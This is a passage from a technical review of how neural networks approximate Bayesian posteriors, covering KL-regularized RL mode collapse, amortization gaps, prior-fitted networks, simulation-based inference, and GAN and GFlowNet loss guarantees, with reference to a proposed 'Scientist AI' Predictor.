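$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model assigns two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta=0.001$, a common setting, the target distribution makes the better answer $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. In Bayesian terms, the developer has treated a small difference in reward as overwhelming evidence. A more flexible network or a better optimizer would only match this target more closely.

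*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that KL regularization "guarantees full-support equilibria and thus prevents mode collapse". The equilibria do have full support, because every answer the base model can give keeps a positive probability, but full support doesn't rule out mode collapse. In the example above, the less likely answer keeps a probability of at most about $4\times10^{-44}$, so in practice it would never appear.

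The optimum can cover several modes if $\beta$ suits the rewards. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one mode has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 0.75, but the base model makes the second about 6.7 times as likely as the first. The two are equally likely at the optimum when $\beta$ is about 0.13. The higher-reward mode is 1.8 times as likely at $\beta=0.1$ and about ten billion times as likely at $\beta=0.01$.

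In mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, correct answers often all get the same reward. The second term in the formula is then zero, so the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between correct answers at any $\beta$. Training should therefore not make a rare correct answer rarer relative to a common one.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The optimum explains the runs that settled on 1 only if the base model's preference was already extreme. It cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because the optimum never reverses the base model's preference between equally rewarded answers. At least those runs seem to have collapsed because of the optimization.

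GX-Chen and colleagues also tried changing the target. They raised the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the base model by just enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to maximizing average reward, and finds that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing the reward by the model's probability of producing that outcome.

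For language models, a developer can often tell which kind of collapse has occurred by comparing the probabilities of two answers, because $Z$ cancels in the formula for their ratio. If the base model gives two equally rewarded answers probabilities in the ratio 60 to 40, the optimum keeps that ratio, so a trained model with a ratio of 999 to one has moved away from the optimum. If the trained model's ratio matches the formula, the developer has to change the reward or $\beta$ to fix the collapse. The comparison works only for answers the developer already knows about.

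## What is lost when one network does inference for every query

Markov chains and ordinary variational inference start from scratch for every data set. Amortized inference trains one network to output an approximate posterior for any input. The computation used for training is shared across all later queries, and each query needs only a single pass through the network instead of a long random walk or a separate optimization. But because the network uses the same weights for every input, its answer for one input can be worse than the result of a calculation done for that input alone. Scientist AI would depend on amortized inference because its Predictor has to estimate posterior probabilities for any statement in any context.

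### The amortization gap

A standard example is the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate data such as images. A decoder network maps a vector of hidden variables $z$ to a distribution over images $x$. Training requires the posterior $p(z\mid x)$ for each image, which is intractable, so an encoder network takes an image and outputs the means and variances of a factorized Gaussian, $q(z\mid x)$, that approximates the posterior. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the evidence lower bound (ELBO), written $\mathcal L[q]$ here.

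Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much accuracy the shared encoder costs. For a given image, let $q^*$ be the member of the family with the highest ELBO. Adding and subtracting $\mathcal L[q^*]$ gives

$$\underbrace{\ln p(x)-\mathcal L[q]}_{\text{total gap}}=\underbrace{\ln p(x)-\mathcal L[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathcal L[q^*]-\mathcal L[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}} .$$

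The total gap is the KL divergence from the encoder's output to the true posterior, and the approximation gap is the same divergence for $q^*$. Optimizing separately for the image would remove the amortization gap but leave the approximation gap. The amortization gap is measured with a trained encoder, so it includes errors from finite training data and imperfect optimization as well as from sharing one network across images.

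Cremer and colleagues ran an optimizer on each image separately to find $q^*$. This was so slow that they used only 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 1,000 of clothing, and 100 colour photographs with simplified pixels. They estimated $\ln p(x)$ by sampling. The table gives the average gaps in nats for encoders with a factorized Gaussian output.

| Images | Encoder | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
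|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | standard | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Digits | larger | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| Clothing | standard | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | larger | 3.65 | 3.09 |
| Photographs | standard | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Cremer and colleagues concluded that amortization was probably the main source of error, especially on harder data. Their results on photographs support this, but on clothing images a larger encoder made amortization the smaller source. In summarizing the result, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) attributes the total error mainly to amortization, while *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes both gaps as significant. The networks were small, and the numbers are now useful mainly for showing that either gap can be the larger one.

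A larger decoder reduced the approximation gap on the digits from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.63 with four, because a flexible decoder can learn hidden variables whose posterior is nearly a factorized Gaussian. The best Gaussian was only 0.43 nats worse than the best flexible approximation in the model trained with Gaussian approximations, but 23 nats worse in the model trained with flexible ones. The small gap is partly due to the model adapting to the approximation, a kind of bias that Turner and Sahani had analysed in time-series models.

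Richer approximating families also reduced the amortization gap. Cremer and colleagues kept one decoder fixed and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. The gap fell from 43 nats with a Gaussian output to 13 with a normalizing flow, because the flow's extra parameters also made the encoder more capable. Some improvements that researchers had credited to a richer family may therefore have come from better amortization.

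The encoder also overfitted more than the decoder. On new images of clothing, a model with a larger encoder had a clearly lower ELBO than a model with a flow, although their estimated likelihoods were similar. *Amortized Inference Regularization* proposes restricting the encoder's capacity so that it generalizes better, whereas others want bigger encoders.

In models of sequences, an encoder may not receive all the data that the posterior depends on. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists published examples of such encoders. Suppose the posterior is a normal distribution with variance 1, and the missing data determine whether its mean is $-3$ or $3$, with each equally likely. For a fixed decoder, the encoder with the highest average ELBO outputs a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, even if it could represent any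 distribution. The KL divergence from this output to either posterior is 4.5 nats, and the output assigns high probability to values that are improbable under both.

### Learning a posterior from simulated tasks

Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) amortize a whole data analysis. A developer writes a program that draws a task from a prior, simulates a small data set for it and holds back one answer. A transformer learns to predict that answer from the rest of the data set and a question. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) argues for this approach. The developer only needs to sample from the prior, trains once for each prior, and never has to represent a posterior over hidden parameters.

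The earlier example of two coins shows why this works. Suppose the program picks the fair or the weighted coin at random, tosses it three times and holds back the third toss. Among simulations that start with two heads, the third toss is heads in 35 out of 52 cases, which is exactly the posterior forecast of 0.673. A network that minimizes log loss on these simulations learns that number without ever applying Bayes' rule. The reason is the one Li and Teng give for sequences, that excess log loss is KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction. If $D$ is the simulated data set, $X$ the question, $\pi$ the exact posterior prediction and $q$ the network's, the excess is

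$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid X,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X,D)\big)\big].$$

This is zero only if $q$ matches $\pi$, but it is an average over simulated data sets. If each data set contains 20 tosses, a run of 20 tails occurs in about one simulation in 2.1 million. Such a run makes it practically certain that the coin is fair, so the exact forecast for the next toss is 0.5. A network that had learned to extrapolate from frequencies might give heads a probability of 0.01. This error would add less than a millionth of a nat to the average loss, too little for a developer to notice. The problem is coverage, the extent to which the training distribution puts probability on the cases where errors matter. The loss does not constrain the network at all on data sets that the simulator never produces. *FIRE* (2026), which builds a regression method on a PFN, states the theorem with this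 restriction and treats the accuracy of the finite trained network as a separate assumption.

As a data set grows, the exact posterior prediction converges, under suitable conditions, to the best available approximation of the truth. Nagler (2023) points out in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that this theorem does not carry over to a prior-data fitted network (PFN), which usually cannot represent the posterior exactly and whose training never reaches the optimum. TabPFN, a PFN for tabular data, was also trained only on data sets with fewer than 1,024 rows. Nothing in its training makes it behave like a posterior on larger data sets, yet its predictions do improve with the extra rows.

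Nagler explains the improvement by splitting the error into variance, which comes from the particular sample, and bias, which remains after averaging over samples. A transformer's attention takes a weighted average of the rows. As the number of rows $n$ grows, each row's weight shrinks, so the squared variance term falls as $1/n$ whatever the network has learned. The bias can vanish for a rich class of problems only if the prediction eventually depends just on rows close to the query, but standard attention always gives distant rows some influence.

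A simulation with five input variables matched this analysis. TabPFN's variance kept falling as $1/n$, while its bias fell until about 1,000 rows and then levelled off. Giving TabPFN only the rows nearest to each query (60 rows for a data set of 10,000) let the bias keep falling but slightly increased the variance.

More recent results are mostly favourable to PFNs. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, split a deployed network's error into prior, context and amortization errors. They measured the amortization error, which is the network's departure from the exact posterior prediction, against a reference calculation under a realistic prior. The networks generally matched the reference very well. Some error persisted, even in larger models, in settings that were rare in training, where independently trained networks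 also disagreed with each other.

Even a network that did exact inference would still have the error that comes from its prior. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a case in which the developer never explicitly chose a prior for the treatment effect, but the simulated tasks imply one. If that prior doesn't match reality, it biases the estimated effect.

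### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

Scientists use similar networks to infer the parameters of simulators, such as the masses of two colliding black holes from a gravitational wave. They can run the simulator forwards but can't compute the likelihood of an observation.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested seven algorithms, two of them amortized. Neural posterior estimation trains a normalizing flow to output the posterior directly. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to distinguish parameters $\theta$ paired with the data $x$ they generated from parameters paired with unrelated data. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the best possible classifier outputs a probability $d$ with

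$$\operatorname{logit} d(\theta,x)=\ln\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x)},$$

and adding the log prior gives the log posterior. The other five algorithms approximate one posterior at a time. Three of them use neural networks and repeatedly run new simulations near the parameters that currently look plausible. The other two are versions of approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps parameters whose simulated data resemble the observation.

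The seven benchmarks were an artificial problem and models of particle collisions, an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, streams of stars and gravitational waves. Hermans and colleagues gave the algorithms between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. They then checked how often a region meant to contain a stated share of the posterior, such as 95%, contained the parameters that had generated the data. This rate is called expected coverage, and it is different from the coverage of a training distribution. Hermans and colleagues tested the amortized networks on at least 5,000 new simulations. For the other methods, they had to repeat the whole inference for each of 300 observations, and the two astronomy simulators were too slow for that.

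Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee its removal. Amortized methods tended to be more cautious than the others. Checking them also took about 200 days of processor time, against 2,800 for a method that starts again for each observation. With an amortized method, a user can test the network that will analyse the real data, whereas repeated runs of a non-amortized method test only the procedure. This is a strong argument for amortization, but the test averages over inputs, so a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass.

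Hermans and colleagues note that all seven algorithms recover the true posterior under ideal conditions, and that users generally can't tell whether those conditions hold. They argue for methods that err on the side of wide regions. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, justifies this preference on the grounds that science proceeds by ruling hypotheses out, so wrongly excluding a true value does more harm than failing to exclude a false one. The same preference probably suits a guardrail with a low threshold, since spreading probability over more hypotheses usually raises a near-zero estimate of harm.

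### Inputs unlike the training simulations

All these tests assumed that the simulator was correct. When it isn't, a network and a Markov chain can fail differently. Suppose each observation is a number $w$ plus noise with variance 1, and $w$ has a standard normal prior. The posterior mean after $n$ observations is their sum divided by $n+1$. This is a case of ridge regression, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses as its example of a Bayesian prediction a network could learn. If the true value is 10 and 99 observations average 10, the formula and a converged Markov chain both give 9.9, even though the prior made such a value extremely unlikely. A network trained on simulations from this prior would practically never have received an average as large as 10, which has a probability of order $10^{-23}$, so its output there would depend on how it extrapolates.

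*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, draws the same contrast between networks and converged Markov chains. The package includes checks that compare the network's internal summary of the real data with its summaries of simulated data. These checks can detect an unusual average in the example above, but probably not an unusual feature that the summary leaves out.

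The exact posterior can also be a poor guide. In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026), turning 10% of the observations into outliers on one side severely biased a posterior based on a learned likelihood, especially for the parameters that control spread and skewness. An exact posterior can shift in the same way. If the assumed noise is Gaussian and 10% of the observations are 10 units too high, the estimated mean rises by about 1. The paper's remedy, like some that Jewson reviews, makes the update less sensitive to outliers, and its estimates stayed centred on the correct values.

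### Testing whether a language model predicts like a Bayesian

Language models adapt to examples in a prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Many papers interpret this as amortized Bayesian inference, with the prior coming from the training text. Experiments with small transformers trained on known families of tasks support this interpretation. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, capable transformers tracked the Bayesian prediction on the families they were trained on but departed from it outside them. By contrast, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes work by Reuter and co-authors in which transformers often stayed close to Markov chain results even when the test data came from a different distribution.

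For a commercial language model nobody knows the prior, so a direct comparison is impossible. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't need it. If the order of the observations carries no information, as in repeated tosses of a coin, a Bayesian's forecasts satisfy

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k .$$

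The martingale property requires that, after 50 tosses, the forecast for toss 51 equal the forecast for toss 75. To obtain the second forecast, the researchers had the model generate tosses 51 to 74 itself and averaged over many continuations. If the two forecasts differ, the model has changed its forecast without receiving any new information.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, up to GPT-4. Most models passed when the prompt contained 50 coin tosses and they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100 tosses. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms. For some models, uncertainty shrank more slowly with extra data than it would for a Bayesian.

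Some of the failures on long continuations are unsurprising. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at some point in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues note this and therefore relied mainly on short continuations. But their conclusion that a model which fails the test follows no reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning is too strong. Any model that generates text one token at a time defines a joint distribution over sequences, and its forecasts are conditional probabilities of that distribution. A Bayesian who suspected that someone might swap the coin after toss 60 would also fail the test. The results are therefore evidence that these models don't treat such data as a Bayesian who knew the order was irrelevant would. They don't settle whether the models approximate a posterior based on their training text, in which order usually matters.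 *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) similarly suggests that mixed training data and prompt design may explain the conflicting results.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that present models do not make exact Bayesian predictions, since reordering the examples in a prompt can change the answer. It defends the weaker claim that models are Bayesian in expectation but not for each particular ordering. It also compares the models with non-Bayesian rules, which is a useful control because the two kinds of rule can give similar forecasts. After seven heads in ten tosses, a Bayesian with a uniform prior forecasts the probability of heads as 0.667 and someone who uses the observed frequency forecasts 0.7, so a forecast near both is weak evidence for either rule.

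Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning the model for consistency also reduced it.

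Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's predictions settling down doesn't prove the martingale property. A forecast can also have that property and still be wrong. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, then repeats its first answer forever. The average probability of A stays at 0.6, so the model passes a test for the property whether or not 0.6 was a sensible forecast. Such tests can show that a predictor is incoherent, but not that it is accurate. They would still apply to Scientist AI's Predictor, because the order in which a query lists facts should not affect the posterior.

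### Refinement, reweighting and ensembles

The most direct remedy for the amortization gap is to start from the network's output and keep optimizing for the given input. In the measurements by Cremer and colleagues, full optimization would recover 37 of the 52 nats lost on photographs. Optimization can't recover the approximation gap, and starting near one mode will usually lead to that mode. It also gives up much of the speed that justified amortization. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) notes the extra computation needed to optimize for every sample, but also warns that a large amortization gap pulls decoder training away from maximum likelihood.

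Importance reweighting corrects the output without changing the network. The program draws samples $z_i$ from $q$ and gives each a weight proportional to $p(x,z_i)/q(z_i\mid x)$. This guarantee is also asymptotic: as the number of samples grows, the weighted samples converge to the true posterior, provided that $q$ gives some probability to every region where the posterior does. Suppose $q$ gives a probability of one in 10,000 to a mode that holds 10% of the posterior. With 100,000 samples, about ten land in that mode, and their large weights restore its share to roughly 10%. With 1,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that none do, in which case the weights look even and the correction appears to have worked. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) recommends monitoring the weights and also comparing a few cases with a more accurate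 sampler. The comparison is the safer check here.

Both remedies require a formula for $p(x,z)$. A variational autoencoder has one, but many simulators and most questions in ordinary language do not. Averaging several networks doesn't require one. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence from the exact posterior to the average of several approximations is never larger than the average of their divergences. In tests by Hermans and colleagues, credible regions from the averaged posterior of five independently trained networks consistently contained the true parameters more often than those from a single network, though the averaged posterior could still be overconfident. Training each network on a different resample of the data did not always help. Hülskamp and colleagues also found that averaging PFNs improved predictions, including for the full-size version of TabICLv2, a recent model.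 Averaging helps because the networks make different errors. If every network learned from simulations that lacked a certain kind of case, they may all make the same mistake.

### The Explainer in Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concedes that a neural network's direct answers can be incoherent and unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Its system therefore includes an Explainer, itself a learned, amortized model, which proposes statements that might help the Predictor $Q$ answer a query. The system samples truth values for these statements from $Q$, uses $Q$ to answer the query in each case and averages the results, which is meant to improve on the direct answers. The paper compares a proposed statement to a proof sketch, which can make it much easier to judge whether a conjecture is true.

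For one proposed statement $z$, the average approximates an identity that holds for the exact posterior:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_n(z\mid x)\,P_n(y\mid x,z)+P_n(\neg z\mid x)\,P_n(y\mid x,\neg z).$$

It holds for any $z$, so the choice of statements would make no difference if the Predictor were exact and the system took enough samples. The Explainer can help only because the direct answer and the average may have different errors.

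Suppose someone asks whether a new compound will injure people. Under the exact posterior, the compound has a 0.1 probability of being toxic. The risk of injury is 0.5 if it is toxic and 0.001 if it isn't, so the overall risk is 0.051. A Predictor trained mostly on harmless compounds might directly output 0.001, which is about 50 times too low. If the Explainer generates the statement "this compound is toxic" and the Predictor estimates the three simpler probabilities correctly, their weighted average is 0.051. This is an advantage over a single pass, since the simpler questions may well be closer to the training data than the original one.

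If the Predictor gives toxicity a probability of only 0.0001, though, the average is 0.00105, barely different from the direct answer. More samples don't help, because their average converges to the value implied by the Predictor's own probabilities. In importance reweighting, a separate formula for $p(x,z)$ can correct a bad proposal, but here the proposed statements get their probabilities from the same network whose answer needs correcting. The paper accurately calls the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

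The Explainer can also fail to propose toxicity at all, in which case the answer stays near 0.001. Because the Explainer must consider whether a recorded claim is true, it would consider toxicity if there were a recorded warning that the compound is toxic, but this rule doesn't help with a hazard that nobody has mentioned. Even when the Explainer proposes the right statement and the Predictor gives it the right probability of 0.1, a system that draws only 20 truth values will miss the toxic case 12% of the time. The system could avoid this for a single statement by evaluating both cases, but 30 statements have about a billion combinations, so it would have to sample.

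Training may reduce these errors, since the paper's objective penalizes probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. In the example, a direct answer of 0.001 conflicts with simpler probabilities that imply 0.051, and training could bring the two into agreement. But a Predictor that gives toxicity a probability of 0.0001 and answers 0.00105 directly is consistent. Correcting it would require training on enough evidence about compounds of this kind. According to the paper, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries after any finite amount of training.

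## Training losses whose only minimum is the correct distribution

Requirement 3.34 for Scientist AI is a training loss that reaches its minimum only at the posterior. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and GFlowNets have such losses for their own targets, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the papers that introduced them. Researchers have since worked out, for both methods, how far a network can be from its target when the loss is close to its minimum.

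### The GAN theorem

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a generated image or a real one and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained the two against each other on the objective

$$\min_{g}\max_{D}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ln D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\big[\ln(1-D(x))\big],$$

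where $p$ is the distribution of the data and $g$ is the generator's distribution.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p(x)/(p(x)+g(x))$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$-\ln 4+\mathrm{KL}\Big(p\,\Big\|\,\frac{p+g}{2}\Big)+\mathrm{KL}\Big(g\,\Big\|\,\frac{p+g}{2}\Big).$$

Both divergences are zero only if $g=p$, so at the only equilibrium the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator always outputs 1/2. As with the ELBO, missing a small mode changes the objective very little. If the missing mode has a probability of $10^{-6}$, the objective is about $7\times10^{-7}$ nats above its minimum.

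In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that $g$ converges to $p$ if capacity is unlimited, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update improves $g$ by a small enough amount. The proof relies on the objective being convex in $g$, but training changes the generator's weights, and the objective is not convex in the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and justified using multilayer networks by their good performance in practice "despite their lack of theoretical guarantees". They also warned that a generator could map many noise inputs to the same output if it trained too long between discriminator updates.

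### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that the discriminator is unlimited. Suppose a generator outputs only $m$ images drawn from the data distribution, each equally often. For any one discriminator, the average output on the $m$ images will probably be within $\varepsilon$ of its average on the full distribution once $m$ is well above $1/\varepsilon^2$. A network with $k$ parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different discriminators, so once $m$ is around $k/\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, no discriminator of that size can distinguish the $m$ images from the full distribution by more than $\varepsilon$.

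With a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 100 million images before those factors. Faces that varied in just 100 yes-or-no features would have about $10^{30}$ combinations. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit is its size. The $m$ images also don't have to come from the training set, so a check for memorized images could miss the problem.

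A discriminator's limited size also has an advantage. For continuous data, the divergence in the 2014 theorem is at its maximum between a distribution and any finite sample from it, so a developer would learn nothing by using it to compare finite samples directly. Arora and colleagues proved that the differences a small discriminator can measure carry over from a moderate number of samples to the full distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* restates this result, with the caveat that it does not guarantee that the game captures every aspect of the data. Similarly, *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes earlier work in which a restricted set of discriminators made the generator match only certain averages of the data.

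The proof shows that a generator with few distinct outputs could win the game, but not that training finds one. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to look for such generators. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Likewise, a generator with $N$ equally likely outputs will probably repeat one within about $\sqrt N$ samples. Arora and Zhang had a program select the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates.

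A batch of about 400 faces from DCGAN, a standard GAN of the time, contained a duplicate at least half the time. This implies at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 in the training set. A variant called ALI needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which implies about a million distinct faces. For a GAN trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, batches of 50 car images were enough, which implies about 2,500 different cars. The duplicates were not copies of training images. In a rough test with discriminators of different sizes, the number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off.

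A duplicate does not prove that a generator has few outputs. If it gives one image a probability of 10% and spreads the rest over a huge number of others, 20 samples will contain a duplicate 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang count such a lopsided distribution as a failure too, which seems right. The generators they tested are from 2017, but the failure allowed by the theory did occur in practice. A discriminator reduced to guessing was therefore weak evidence that a GAN had learned its target, even though the 2014 theorem was correct.

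### How GFlowNets work

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns from a reward rather than from examples. It builds an object $x$, such as a molecule or an evolutionary tree, step by step, and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a positive reward $R(x)$. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the target distribution is the posterior.

Several routes, called trajectories, usually lead to the same object, and the network has to account for this. For example, suppose the network chooses two letters in turn, each A or B, and their order doesn't matter. It can end with AA, AB or BB, and two trajectories lead to AB. If the rewards for AA, AB and BB are 1, 4 and 3, the total reward $Z$ is 8, so the correct probabilities are 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8.

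The network learns a forward policy, $P_F$, which gives the probability of each next step, and an estimate $\hat Z$ of the total reward. A backward policy, $P_B$, divides each object's reward among the trajectories that lead to it. The developer can fix this policy in advance, here by giving half of AB's reward to each route. The trajectory balance loss for a trajectory $\tau$ that ends at $x$ is

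$$\ell(\tau)=\tfrac12 h(\tau)^2,\qquad h(\tau)=\ln\frac{\hat Z\,P_F(\tau)}{R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)} .$$

The following policy, with $\hat Z=8$, makes the loss zero on all four trajectories.

| Trajectory | $P_F(\tau)$ | $\hat Z\,P_F(\tau)$ | $R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then AA | 3/8 × 1/3 | 1 | 1 × 1 |
| A, then AB | 3/8 × 2/3 | 2 | 4 × 1/2 |
| B, then AB | 5/8 × 2/5 | 2 | 4 × 1/2 |
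| B, then BB | 5/8 × 3/5 | 3 | 3 × 1 |

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the network samples correctly on any such graph. When $h(\tau)=0$, $\hat Z P_F(\tau)=R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)$. Summing both sides over all trajectories to $x$ gives $\hat Z$ times the probability of producing $x$ on the left, and $R(x)$ on the right. Summing over all objects then gives $\hat Z=Z$, without $Z$ having to be known in advance, so the network produces $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$.

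Other losses compare flows at smaller scales. Flow matching requires the total flow into each intermediate state to equal the flow out, and detailed balance compares forward and backward flow on each step. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) proves that certain combinations of state flows and transition probabilities uniquely determine the whole flow. According to *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022), all these objectives give correct sampling at their global optimum.

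### When the loss is small but not zero

Suppose the network in the letters example starts with B once in a million attempts and otherwise with A, continues with the correct probabilities after the first letter, and has $\hat Z=3$. It produces BB with probability $6\times10^{-7}$ instead of 0.375. The loss is practically zero on both trajectories through A and about 103 on both trajectories through B. If training averages the loss over trajectories that the network generates, the average is 0.0001. A developer who estimates this average from 10,000 trajectories has a 99% chance of seeing none through B, and would then measure a loss of almost exactly zero.

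As the network chooses B even less often, the average loss approaches zero. Among networks that give every step a nonzero probability, only a correct one has an average loss of exactly zero. But the loss can approach zero while the network approaches a wrong distribution. Requirement 3.34 rules out this kind of training because the network must also converge to the posterior whenever the loss approaches its minimum.

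To avoid this danger, practitioners make the network explore. If it takes a random step 5% of the time during training, it starts with B 2.5% of the time, and the average loss is about 2.6 instead of 0.0001. In a larger graph, random steps may not be enough. If reaching a missing mode takes 30 particular steps, each with a 2.5% chance, the network reaches it with a probability of about $10^{-48}$. A Markov chain moves slowly between modes for much the same reason.

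### How one imbalance affects the whole distribution

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, calculated the damage from an imbalance at one place in the graph. They started with a balanced network with total flow $F$, added a flow $\delta$ on one edge and passed it on to the objects below that edge. If those objects have a total target probability of $\pi_D$, and the least probable of them has $\pi_{\min}$, then the total variation distance between the network's distribution and the target satisfies

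$$\frac{\delta}{F+\delta}\,(1-\pi_D)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{F+\delta}\,(1-\pi_{\min}).$$

In a binary tree with 1,024 equally probable objects, a flow that is 10% too high on one of the first two edges gives a total variation distance of at least 0.024, while the same error on an edge to a single object gives only 0.0001. A detailed balance loss penalizes the same log-ratio error equally in both places, so distributions with very different errors can have the same average loss. To stop the early steps from dominating the loss, da Silva and colleagues weighted each step by one over the number of objects below it. This sped up training on two of four benchmark tasks and made little difference on the other two.

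They also found a cause of imbalance that training cannot remove. Many GFlowNets build graphs, such as molecules, using a graph neural network that describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. Some nodes in different positions get identical descriptions, so the network must give the same probability to any two steps that differ only in which of these nodes they connect. In one experiment, two such steps led to graphs with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The network chose each half the time, and the total variation distance from the target distribution stayed at 0.4 throughout training. Giving the network descriptions of the graph each step would produce solved the problem. Ordinary graph neural networks can represent any target distribution over trees if the GFlowNet builds the trees one edge at a time.

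This failure is visible in the loss. If training samples both steps equally often, trajectory balance cannot fall below 0.60 in this example. But users often judged GFlowNets by other measures, such as how many high-reward objects they had found or whether the average reward was as high as it should be. Da Silva and colleagues tested two published GFlowNet variants without the constraint that an object's flow must equal its reward. Without that constraint, the variants can sample from the wrong distribution even with zero loss on every step. Both still scored 100% on the average-reward measure in every test, while an ordinary GFlowNet that had learned the target well scored between 81% and 97%. Da Silva and colleagues give reasons to believe that some of the original experiments on the two variants lacked the constraint. If so, the correct distribution was not the only minimum of the loss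 used in those experiments.

Their proposed replacement, flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), takes small sets of objects and, within each set, rescales the network's probabilities to sum to one and does the same for the rewards. It then computes the total variation distance between the two and averages this distance over the sets. Rescaling cancels the unknown $Z$, and if every possible set of a given size has some chance of selection, FCS is zero only when the network is correct. On two tasks where the team could compute both measures, FCS had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with the true total variation distance and was up to about 1,000 times faster to compute. In practice, the sets come from batches of sampled trajectories, so FCS can't detect a missing mode that never appears in those batches.

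### A bound on every trajectory

A network can also have a large loss when its distribution is almost right. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) considers a tree of equally rewarded objects in which the network has learned all but one. If the tree has 59,049 objects (depth ten, with three branches at each step) and the network gives the last object a millionth of its proper flow, the total variation distance is about 0.00002, but $h^2$ on the trajectory to that object is 191. One such trajectory can dominate a training batch, which helps explain the spikes that practitioners see in GFlowNet losses.

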